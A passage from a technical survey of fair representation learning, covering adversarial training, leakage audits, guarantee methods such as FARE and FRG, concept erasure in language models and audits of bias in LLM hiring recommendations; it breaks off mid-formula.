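In tests on Adult, the prototype method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination. But a random forest, a classifier that can use non-linear patterns, recovered the protected attribute from the prototype shares. The variational method removed more information about the protected attribute while keeping most of what predicted income. Adding the MMD penalty to the variational autoencoder also reduced discrimination considerably.

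Removing information can even improve accuracy when that information is irrelevant to the prediction. In photographs of 38 people under different lighting, the method removed much of the information about lighting, and accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to about 85%. In fair classification, removing information about A rarely improves accuracy, because A usually correlates with the recorded outcome.

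### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, measured the difference between groups another way, by training an extra neural network, the adversary, to predict A from Z. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, Z probably contains little information about A.

Let h(Z) be the adversary's estimate of the probability that A = 1. Its performance is

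D = E[A log h(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − h(Z))],

which is 0 for perfect predictions and negative otherwise. With θ for the settings of the encoder, decoder and predictor, and φ for those of the adversary, the objective is

min over θ, max over φ: λ_x L_x + λ_y L_y + λ_a D.

Training is a minimax problem because one set of networks minimises the quantity that the other maximises. The reconstruction and prediction losses serve the same purposes as in the prototype method. Without them, the encoder could hide group membership by giving everyone the same Z.

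The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a small random batch of records and encode their features as Z.
2. From Z, compute the decoder's reconstruction of X, the predictor's estimate of Y and the adversary's estimate of A.
3. In one round, hold θ fixed and adjust φ to increase the objective, which makes the adversary better at predicting A.
4. In the next round, hold φ fixed and adjust θ to reduce the objective, which makes A harder to predict from Z while keeping X and Y easy to recover.
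5. Keep alternating with fresh batches.

Training an encoder against an adversary is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to converge. If the adversary is too good, its errors give the encoder very little to learn from, and if it is too weak, fooling it doesn't show that the representation hides group membership. Edwards and Storkey found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above about 90%, and to pause the encoder's when that accuracy fell below about 60%.

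The adversarial method scored higher than the prototype method on both Adult and the records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission to hospital and the protected attribute was race. Each model's score was its accuracy minus t times its discrimination, and the adversarial method scored higher at every value of t tested, from 0 to 3. The differences were statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on the diabetes records. Both methods had the same number of attempts at finding good settings, so the comparison was reasonably even.

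Later researchers tried to make training more stable and remove more group information from the representations. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) combined an adversary with a variational autoencoder. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) damped the interaction between the encoder and the adversary, and noted that a stronger adversary might still find group information that a weak one had missed.

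### Matching the adversary to a fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues showed that the adversary's loss matters too. They gave an example in which Z is a single 0 or 1 and one group is much smaller than the other. Scaled up to 1,000 people, it looks like this:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 920 | 30 |
| Group 1 | 30 | 20 |

An adversary trained on D estimates a 3% chance that someone with Z = 0 belongs to group 1, and a 40% chance for someone with Z = 1. Both are below 50%, so its best guess is always group 0, and the guesses reveal no difference between the groups. But a vendor who accepted everyone with Z = 1 would accept 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

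Madras and colleagues instead score the adversary by the difference between its average outputs for the two groups:

V(h) = E[h(Z) | A = 1] − E[h(Z) | A = 0]

In the example, the best adversary is h(Z) = Z. Its score of 0.37 equals the gap in acceptance rates that the vendor could create.

The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap in acceptance rates between the groups for any classifier g that a vendor might train on Z. If g accepts group 1 more often, using g itself as the adversary gives a score equal to this gap. If g accepts group 0 more often, using 1 − g does the same. The best possible adversary must score at least as high.

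The same argument covers other criteria if the adversary compares only people with the same outcome:

| Criterion | Groups compared among | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | everyone | one difference in average outputs |
| Equalized odds | people with Y = 1, and separately people with Y = 0 | the two differences added together |
| Equal opportunity | people with the favourable outcome only | one difference in average outputs |

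For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the outcome Y, because it may need a different rule for each value of Y. Its best score then sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates.

All these limits assume the best possible adversary, but training only approximates it. An adversary could instead receive only one classifier's predictions, but it would then do little more than penalise that classifier's own gap. Giving the adversary Z also protects against gaps in classifiers trained on Z later. Separate methods test how much group information remains in Z or guarantee a limit on it.

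On the Adult dataset, matching the adversary's objective to the fairness criterion tended to give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, especially when the allowed gap between groups was small. Results were uneven elsewhere, which Madras and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

Their main experiment tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. They trained an encoder on Heritage Health data to hide whether patients were over 70, using an equalized odds adversary that compared patients with the same recorded risk of death. Other classifiers, with no fairness correction, then used Z to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. On average, the equalized odds gap was about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the original data, and the adversarial encoder gave the smallest gap in seven of the ten tasks. For one condition the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.20, but for another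 it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

This is a real improvement, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that any vendor's predictions will be fair. The proof doesn't cover these new tasks, because equalized odds depends on the outcome and the adversary had access only to the original one. Demographic parity does carry over, because its definition doesn't use the outcome, Y. Penalising unfairness in the original classifier's predictions did not help on the new tasks. On average, its internal representation gave gaps similar to those from a classifier trained with no correction.

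### Aligning the groups within each outcome

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) developed the equalized odds version further in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* by using two separate adversaries, one for people with Y = 0 and one for people with Y = 1. If Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same Y, any classifier trained on Z must accept the same share of those people from each group, so it satisfies equalized odds.

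They also replaced the usual error rate with the balanced error rate, which adds the error rates for the two classes so that the larger class does not dominate. For the adversaries, the classes are the two groups. In practice, this gives more weight to records from the smaller group, which also corrects the fault in the 1,000-person example. Someone with Z = 1 is much more typical of group 1 than of group 0, so a weighted adversary predicts group 1.

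Aligning the groups this way lets acceptance rates differ, but by no more than the base rates do. With the hiring archive's recorded base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups accepts 50% of group 0 and 44% of group 1. It also makes mistakes about 20% of each group. Zhao and colleagues proved that under equalized odds, the groups' overall error rates differ by

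|p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|,

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates and FNR is the false negative rate, here 0.2. The error rates are therefore equal whenever false positives and false negatives are equally common among the people who could suffer them.

On Adult, the other methods left a difference of about 12 percentage points between men's and women's error rates. Zhao and colleagues' method almost eliminated this difference at its strongest setting, but made noticeably more errors overall. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, and balancing the error rates gives that quarter as much weight as the other three quarters. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are about equally common, the method lost less accuracy than the other methods did.

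The method relies on the recorded outcome. In the hiring archive, the 600 members of group 1 whom the raters failed include 100 qualified people, while all 500 whom they failed in group 0 are unqualified. If the groups are perfectly aligned within each recorded outcome, a classifier can accept 100 of the 600 only by also accepting about 83 of the 500. An encoder trained for demographic parity avoids this problem because L_z, the MMD penalty and the parity adversary don't use Y, but it will also hide a real difference between the groups.

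Nobody can have both kinds of alignment when the base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if Z has the same distribution in both groups overall and also within each outcome, it contains no information about Y. For a yes-or-no decision, the reason is simple. With equal true and false positive rates in both groups, the acceptance rates differ by

|p₀ − p₁| × |TPR − FPR|.

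In the hiring example this is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. It can be zero only if TPR = FPR, meaning the classifier accepts positives and negatives at the same rate.

Matsui Smola and Smola also worked out how much information a representation can keep for a given amount of unfairness. They retrained prototype, variational and adversarial encoders on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data, and most fell well short of this theoretical limit. Choosing a separate, partly random cut-off for each group came much closer. So when A is recorded and there is only one decision to make, separate cut-offs may be a better choice than a fair representation. However, these cut-offs don't help with a vendor's other tasks, and finding the best representation for a whole family of tasks is still an open problem.

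### What methods from 2025 and 2026 change

Some recent methods don't use an adversary. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the numbers in Z into two parts. Numbers that vary little among people with the same outcome go into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses. Numbers that vary little among people in the same group go into a Sensitive Space, which the classifier never receives. A penalty related to the MMD reduces the dependence between the Fair Space and A, and a matching reward increases the dependence between the Sensitive Space and A.

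The second part seems to help. On celebrity photographs, an uncorrected model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 53 percentage points. The penalty alone cut this gap to 27 points, and the full method cut it to 18.

On Adult, FairSplit reduced the gap from 19.4 points to 1.0. Average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks people, fell from 77% to 73%. An adversarial method with the same average precision left a gap of 6.1 points, and its results varied widely from run to run. Two other methods did about as well as FairSplit on demographic parity, which compares only acceptance rates, but their gaps in true positive rates rose above 30 points, compared with 9 for the uncorrected model and 8 for FairSplit.

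FairSplit can also be added to large pretrained image models without retraining them. Shkabrii and colleagues learned a Fair Space for one facial attribute on top of three such models, then used it to predict another attribute. The gap between men and women fell from 21–24 points to 9–12. But a non-linear classifier can still recover the protected attribute from the Fair Space, and the method's theoretical guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

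Other researchers have kept the adversary and tried to improve it. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, 2026) uses a type of network built from adjustable curves to make training more stable, and updates the strength of the fairness penalty during training. The researchers tested the method on two sets of admissions records. *FairITR* (2026) applies an adversary to models that recommend treatments.

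All these methods need to know A during training, and many institutions never recorded it. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes one solution, which is to train an extra network to estimate the missing values and then train the adversary on both known and estimated values. This works only if enough people's groups are known. If nobody's group is known, adversarial methods can still try to improve results for whoever is worst off, but they cannot guarantee fairness to any particular group. Wrong labels may do more damage than missing ones. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed 30% of the group labels from the celebrity photographs, FairSplit still cut the gap from 53 points to 28, but when 30% of the labels were wrong, the benefit disappeared.

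*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lets the impartial party promise, at a confidence level the user chooses, that no vendor's classifier will exceed the user's limit on the gap in positive predictions. The algorithm trains an encoder on part of the data, then trains an adversary against the finished encoder. It tests that adversary on records that neither has used. If the test fails, it reports "No Solution Found" and releases no encoder.

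## Is the protected information really gone?

The adversary used in training cannot show whether a representation Z still reveals the protected attribute A, because training shaped the encoder to defeat that adversary. An auditor therefore freezes the finished encoder, encodes records for which A is known, and trains a new classifier, often called an attacker, to predict A from Z. The auditor then tests the attacker on records it has not seen. If it beats chance by a statistically significant margin, Z leaks information about A.

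A successful attacker settles the matter, however many others have failed, because its success is the leak. A failed attacker shows only that one kind of classifier, with one set of training records, found no pattern. Suppose an encoder turns the test result and address in the hiring archive into a single number:

| Applicant | Z |
|---|---|
| Qualified, north | 0.9001 |
| Qualified, south | 0.9000 |
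| Unqualified, north | 0.1001 |
| Unqualified, south | 0.1000 |

A neural network trained on these numbers would probably ignore a difference of 0.0001 and predict group membership no better than chance. But the last digit still shows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south. Since 80% of group 1 lives in the north and 80% of group 0 in the south, a vendor who noticed the digit could correctly identify the group of 80% of applicants.

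Checking the numbers in Z one at a time is no safer. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. Each is "yes" for half of each group, so neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group. But the two answers match for every member of one group and differ for every member of the other, so together they identify everyone's group.

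### An early warning from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network on 166,000 tweets to tell positive messages from negative ones, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race. The race labels were estimates based on wording and location. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, but a new attacker with the same design, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%.

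Adversarial training removed some of the protected information, since an attacker scored 64.5% against a network trained without an adversary. Training with five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's score to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task.

Elazar and Goldberg also reported leaks of age and gender in another collection of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the attackers on text from other sources, and accuracy mostly fell to around 50%. The attackers had learned quirks of one sample that would not help predict the age or gender of new people. An auditor therefore needs fresh records for the final test, preferably from a different source. The race result passed only a weaker test, on new tweets from the same collection.

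### Why a network can keep everything

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, offer a theoretical reason to expect leaks. Their theorem uses mutual information, written I(Z; A), which measures how much Z reveals about A and is zero if Z reveals nothing. It also concerns activation functions, the fixed curves that a neural network applies to the numbers in each layer. Some of these curves, such as the sigmoid, are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem says that if a network is deterministic and its activation functions are one-to-one, then at every layer

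I(Z; A) = I(X; A).

The network loses no information about A at all. The proof uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. If no two different sets of features produce the same Z, then knowing Z is as good as knowing X. It follows that H(Z) = H(X) and, for the same reason, H(Z, A) = H(X, A). Mutual information depends only on these entropies and on H(A):

I(Z; A) = H(Z) + H(A) − H(Z, A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X, A) = I(X; A).

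In the hiring example, an applicant's features carry 0.28 bits of information about A, where 1 bit would identify the group with certainty. The four values of Z are all different, so Z also carries 0.28 bits. Training could move the Z values for northerners and southerners even closer together, but Z would carry the same information as long as those values remained different.

The theorem is slightly too strong. Each layer also takes weighted sums of its inputs, which can merge different people into the same representation even when the activation function cannot. For example, a network that gives the address a weight of exactly zero discards it. Cerrato and colleagues assume that people are never merged in this way, even when Z contains fewer numbers than X. Still, training adjusts weights in small steps and will rarely reach the exact values that would merge people, so the theorem probably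 describes ordinary networks fairly well.

There are three main ways to escape it:

- **Noise.** If the encoder adds randomness, a northerner and a southerner can receive the same Z.
- **Rounding.** Cutting Z to three decimal places in the hiring example merges north with south and removes all 0.28 bits. Every computer rounds eventually, but usually much too finely to help.
- **Activation functions that are not one-to-one.** The popular ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge people who differed.

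The theorem also says nothing about how easily an attacker can extract the information. Cerrato and colleagues tested that separately.

### Ten years of methods, tested again

They ran eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and two sets of census data, one from Alaska and one from Hawaii. For each combination, they split the data at random 15 times and chose the settings that best predicted the outcome. They then retrained the model with eleven weights on fairness, from none to the maximum. After each run, an automated tool searched many types of classifier for the best attacker, and they tested how well it predicted A on held-out records. In total, this took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by the automated tool.

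Four of the methods, including the variational fair autoencoder, used noise or rounding. At high fairness weights, attackers did little better than chance against them. One of the four rounded without adding noise, so rounding alone can be enough. The other four methods used neither: an adversarial classifier, a network with an MMD penalty, a method based on invertible networks, and the prototype method. Attackers stayed well above chance against these at many or all weights.

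Switching the adversarial classifier to ReLU did not reliably remove the information either. Removal is possible with ReLU because the theorem no longer applies, but training still has to achieve it.

The prototype method may hide protected information better than Cerrato and colleagues found. The software they used released each person's exact prototype shares, whereas picking one prototype at random would have added noise. They also chose most settings with the fairness weight at zero, so tuning the model for secrecy might have hidden more.

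All eight methods made about equally fair decisions, but judging a representation by the decisions of one classifier can be misleading. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best combination of accuracy and fairness, yet its representation still leaked protected information. One possible explanation, from Cerrato and colleagues, is that when A is correlated with the outcome, a final classifier that predicts the outcome poorly also tends to treat the groups alike, whatever Z contains. Another vendor could train a stronger classifier on the same Z and bring the disparity back.

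### From failed attacks to guarantees

Guarantees build on the limit that Madras and colleagues proved: no vendor's classifier can create a larger gap in acceptance rates than the best possible attacker's score. Here it is convenient to measure an attacker by its balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the shares of group 0 and group 1 that it identifies correctly. If h* is the best possible attacker, then for any classifier g trained on Z,

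gap in acceptance rates of g ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1.

If the best attacker's balanced accuracy is only 55%, for example, no vendor can create a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

For each value of Z, the best attacker guesses the group in which that value is more common. Nobody can calculate how common each value is when an ordinary neural network produces Z, so the solution is to build an encoder that makes this calculation possible.

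*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses two invertible encoders, one for each group. Because each can run backwards, an engineer can work out how common a value of Z is from how common the original features were, correcting for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes them. Each encoder is one-to-one, but members of different groups can still receive the same Z because they pass through different encoders.

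Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, object that this bound depends on accurate estimates of how common the original features are, which are available only under restrictive assumptions. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. Finding the best attacker then only requires counting each group's members in each cell.

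If a tree sorts the hiring archive by test result, each cell is half group 0 and half group 1, so the best attacker can only guess a person's group, and the limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is zero. If the tree sorts by address instead, the northern cell has 800 members of group 1 and 200 of group 0, and the southern cell has the reverse. The best attacker then has a balanced accuracy of 80%, and the limit is 60 points, which a vendor could reach by accepting only northerners. FARE builds its tree by rewarding splits that separate the recorded outcomes and keep the groups mixed.

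Since these counts come from a sample, FARE adds margins of error for the size of each group, the mix within each cell and the share of people in each cell. The final limit holds with 95% probability, whatever classifier the vendor uses. On Heritage Health, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, against a guaranteed limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but none exceeded the limit.

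FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of an uncorrected model's, but its guarantees can be loose. Reusing its representations for five other medical predictions gave guaranteed limits of 12 to 73 points. In one case, the guaranteed limit was 57 points, while the measured gap was at most 5. Larger datasets allow tighter limits.

### Choosing the guarantee in advance

With FARE, the user trains an encoder and then learns what limit it can guarantee. FRG, the algorithm that Luo and colleagues developed, lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of failure, δ. It promises that

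P(no classifier trained on Z has a gap above ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random draw of training records, and a result of "No Solution Found" counts as satisfying the guarantee. With δ = 0.1, at most one run in ten should release an encoder that breaks the limit. More than 10% of the released encoders can still be unfair, because the guarantee counts all runs. For example, an algorithm that returned "No Solution Found" in nine runs out of ten and released an unfair encoder in the tenth would satisfy it.

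The encoder is a variational autoencoder. During training, FRG requires the encoder to look likely to pass the later test with some margin. For the test, FRG runs the adversary on held-out records, pairs members of the two groups, and calculates a confidence interval for the average difference in the adversary's predictions. It releases the encoder only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

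Suppose ε is 0.08, δ is 0.1, and the adversary guesses "group 1" for 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The measured gap is 0.05. With 2,000 pairs, the top of the confidence interval is

0.05 + 1.65 × 0.705 / √2000 = 0.076,

where 0.705 is the standard deviation of the differences. The encoder passes. With 500 pairs, the top of the interval is 0.102 and FRG reports "No Solution Found". It doesn't try again with another encoder, because with enough attempts an unfair one would pass by luck.

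The promise depends on three assumptions. The records must be independent draws from the population in which vendors will use the encoder. There must be enough records for Student's t-test to be reliable. The adversary must also be the best possible one, but FRG can only train a good one. This last assumption is the most worrying because a second attacker has often found what the first one missed. FARE does not need this assumption. Luo and colleagues tried replacing the adversary with a mathematical limit on mutual information, but the limit was so conservative that the representations lost much of their usefulness.

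They compared FRG with six other methods, including FARE and the adversarial methods of Madras and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The protected attribute was sex in Adult and Heritage Health, and marital status in Californian census data. They set δ at 0.1, tried four or five values of ε on each dataset, and trained every method on 20 different samples.

FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and released an encoder in at least 90%. Among the other methods, only FARE was similarly reliable on all three datasets. Several methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, and failures were more common when the final classifier was trained to predict A itself. FRG usually predicted outcomes better than FARE, especially under tight limits. The bounds FARE guaranteed were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted.

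These results are encouraging, but 20 runs are too few to measure a 10% failure rate precisely. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The final classifiers were also neural networks much like FRG's adversary, so an automated search like the one Cerrato and colleagues ran would be a harder test.

Very strict guarantees can also leave the encoded data with little predictive value. Luo and colleagues tested ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult. With small safety margins during the encoder's training, FRG never found a solution. With larger margins it did, but the resulting classifiers scored only 0.59 at ranking people, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.50 with the largest margins.

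### Why no guarantee covers every population and task

Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, someone in one group must get a "yes" and someone in the other must get a "no". In a population where half the people are like the first person and half are like the second, the gap in acceptance rates between the groups is 100 percentage points.

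That population is extreme, but ordinary changes can also break a guarantee. Suppose an encoder keeps only the test result from the hiring archive. Half of each group passed the test, so no classifier trained on the encoder's output Z can produce a gap between the groups. The next year, the employer advertises in different places, and 70% of applicants from group 0 and 40% from group 1 pass. Interviewing everyone who passed now produces a gap of 30 points, although the encoder hasn't changed. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap will be after a realistic change, because that depends on who applies.

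A guarantee of equalized odds can fail on a new task, even if the population stays the same, because the outcomes are different. Suppose Z can predict both loan repayment and job performance perfectly, and the groups' base rates for repayment differ by 10 points. If every classifier trained on Z satisfies equalized odds for both tasks, then the perfect repayment classifier must also satisfy equalized odds when used to predict job performance.

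This classifier's acceptance rates differ by 10 points. Under equalized odds, that gap equals the difference in base rates for job performance multiplied by |TPR − FPR|. The multiplier is below 1 unless the two tasks are effectively the same, so the base rates for job performance must differ by more than 10 points. But if we use the perfect job-performance classifier to predict repayment, the same reasoning shows that those base rates differ by less than 10 points. This is a contradiction, so no such Z can exist.

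The contradiction disappears if the groups have equal base rates in both tasks. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result that depends on the same condition. A representation can satisfy seven group criteria exactly on an unknown task only when base rates are equal, and otherwise it can guarantee them only approximately.

The guarantees of FARE and FRG cover demographic parity only in the population that supplied the records, so none of this contradicts them. Lechner and colleagues point out that designers who reported success nearly always had data from the population in which they measured fairness. University applicants differ between programmes and from year to year, so an encoder that passed the test on this year's applicants would need testing again on next year's.

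## Can group membership be removed from a language model's representations?

FARE and FRG start from a table in which the protected attribute A has its own column. A language model that screens CVs starts from text, where names, pronouns, colleges and clubs can all reveal A, so there is no single column to hide. The historical data also differs. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which contains plenty of past prejudice, and then post-train it on curated examples of how it should respond. An employer can use the model without any historical data of its own, and usually can't inspect the data the model was trained on.

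The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer as it processes a CV. Retraining a large model to hide A would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the activations of a finished model, an approach called concept erasure.

### Erasing a direction

Networks often represent a concept as a direction in activation space. For example, activations for CVs with women's names may lie further along one direction, on average, than those for CVs with men's names. Linear erasure finds that direction and removes the difference along it.

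Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly what this achieves. If the average representation is the same in both groups, no linear predictor of A can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any of the standard (convex) training losses. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can. Their method equalises the averages with a single formula and needs no adversary:

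r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W "whitens" the data, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that lies along the direction linked to A, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes that part. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the representations least, measured by squared distance.

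Suppose a model summarises each CV in the hiring archive with two numbers. The first is 1 if the raters passed the applicant and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the applicant's name suggests group 1 and 0 if it suggests group 0, and names always indicate the correct group. LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone. The raters passed 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the first number also differs between the groups on average. LEACE removes this difference by subtracting 0.05 from the first number in group 0 and adding 0.05 to it in group 1.

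| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, group 0 | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.5) |
| Passed, group 1 | (1, 1) | (1.05, 0.5) |
| Failed, group 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.05, 0.5) |
| Failed, group 1 | (0, 1) | (0.05, 0.5) |
| Average in group 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.45, 0.5) |
| Average in group 1 | (0.4, 1) | (0.45, 0.5) |

After LEACE, any linear score has the same average in both groups. But the four kinds of applicant still have four different values, so a non-linear classifier could identify everyone's group. Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. An employer who accepted everyone whose first number was above 0.5 would reproduce the raters' decisions exactly, accepting 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. With a cut-off of 1, the employer would accept 40% of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

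The same kind of leak occurs in real activations, though they are much noisier than this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of face photographs from four image models. In all four, the erased attribute was still detectable among people with the same outcome. In chest X-rays, whether a patient had a chest tube was still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis.

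They also proved a result like Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem, but for averages. When A and the outcome are correlated, the groups' averages cannot match both overall and within each outcome unless the representation loses all linear signal about the outcome. He and colleagues offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each outcome instead. In the example, this variant would remove the information in the names but keep the raters' verdicts, including the 100 wrong ones. Both versions guarantee equal averages only on the data used to fit them.

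Other methods try to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering A. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder whose decoder receives A separately, as in the variational fair autoencoder, and penalise any statistical dependence between Z and A. They tested it on language-model representations of short biographies. With one language model, a new classifier could predict gender from Z with only 56% accuracy, which is close to chance, while another classifier could identify the right profession out of 28 for 74% of people. The best earlier method reached about 61% on profession when gender was equally well hidden. The theoretical guarantee holds only if reconstruction and independence are both perfect, and training may not achieve either. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

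### Editing a model that screens CVs

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether erasure changes language models' hiring recommendations. They took real IT workers' CVs, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each person. Any difference in the recommendations for two versions of the same CV had to come from the name or pronouns.

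Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

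Asking the models to explain their reasoning sometimes closed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. The explanations didn't help detect it. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. For each layer, they computed the difference between the average activations for two groups, using a separate set of synthetic examples. They rescaled this difference to get a direction u of length 1, and found the midpoint b between the two groups along it. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation v with

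v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint in that direction and leaves the other directions alone. They did this for race and for gender, at every layer and every word or part of a word.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs had no names and only a college affiliation hinted at race, even though the directions came from examples that stated race or suggested it through names. Deleting names, the usual way to anonymise a CV, would have left the college in place.

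The table shows the side effects of the edit. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and the interview rates are for a realistic prompt.

| Model | Exam score, before and after | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
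| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, but this was measured with an exam in academic subjects, which doesn't test whether a model has become worse at judging candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Raising one race's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the average by only 6, and this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit probably made it more lenient towards everyone. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which employers don't have when they rent a commercial model.

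### Which way does the bias run?

A model that simply reproduced historical hiring would be expected to favour White applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

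The direction broadly matches what Karvonen and Marks found, though the gaps are smaller. The prompts were also simpler and didn't describe the company's culture.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) traces the pattern to post-training. In the study, 29 models chose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with gender, race and disability stated on each CV. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In matched pairs of models, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after post-training as before.

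That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the contents of the CVs had almost no effect on the models before post-training, and post-training also made qualifications count for three to five times as much. Still, the disadvantage for disabled candidates grew while the other two groups gained. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the safety examples covered the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or racial minorities, at least in the one model family whose training data they could examine.

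Other audits disagree about the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study by An and colleagues of more than 360,000 CVs, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Averaging over all Black candidates could hide this difference. Wang and colleagues tested for such an interaction between race and gender and found no significant one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name to a CV raised scores in some models and lowered them in others. The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts the common finding of higher scores for women with a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of adverts in male-dominated fields.

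An employer therefore can't assume that a model has inherited the old prejudice. Adding points for Black candidates would widen the gap in many recent models, which already favour them. Moving activations to a midpoint avoids this mistake because the same edit works whichever group the model favours.

### When removing correlations makes predictions less fair

Pretrained models now exist for tables too. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes TabPFN, which learns from millions of synthetic tables. An institution gives it past records with their outcomes as examples, and it predicts outcomes for new cases without further training.

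Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tried a standard linear correction on such models. For each feature z, it computes

z* = z − w(a − ā),

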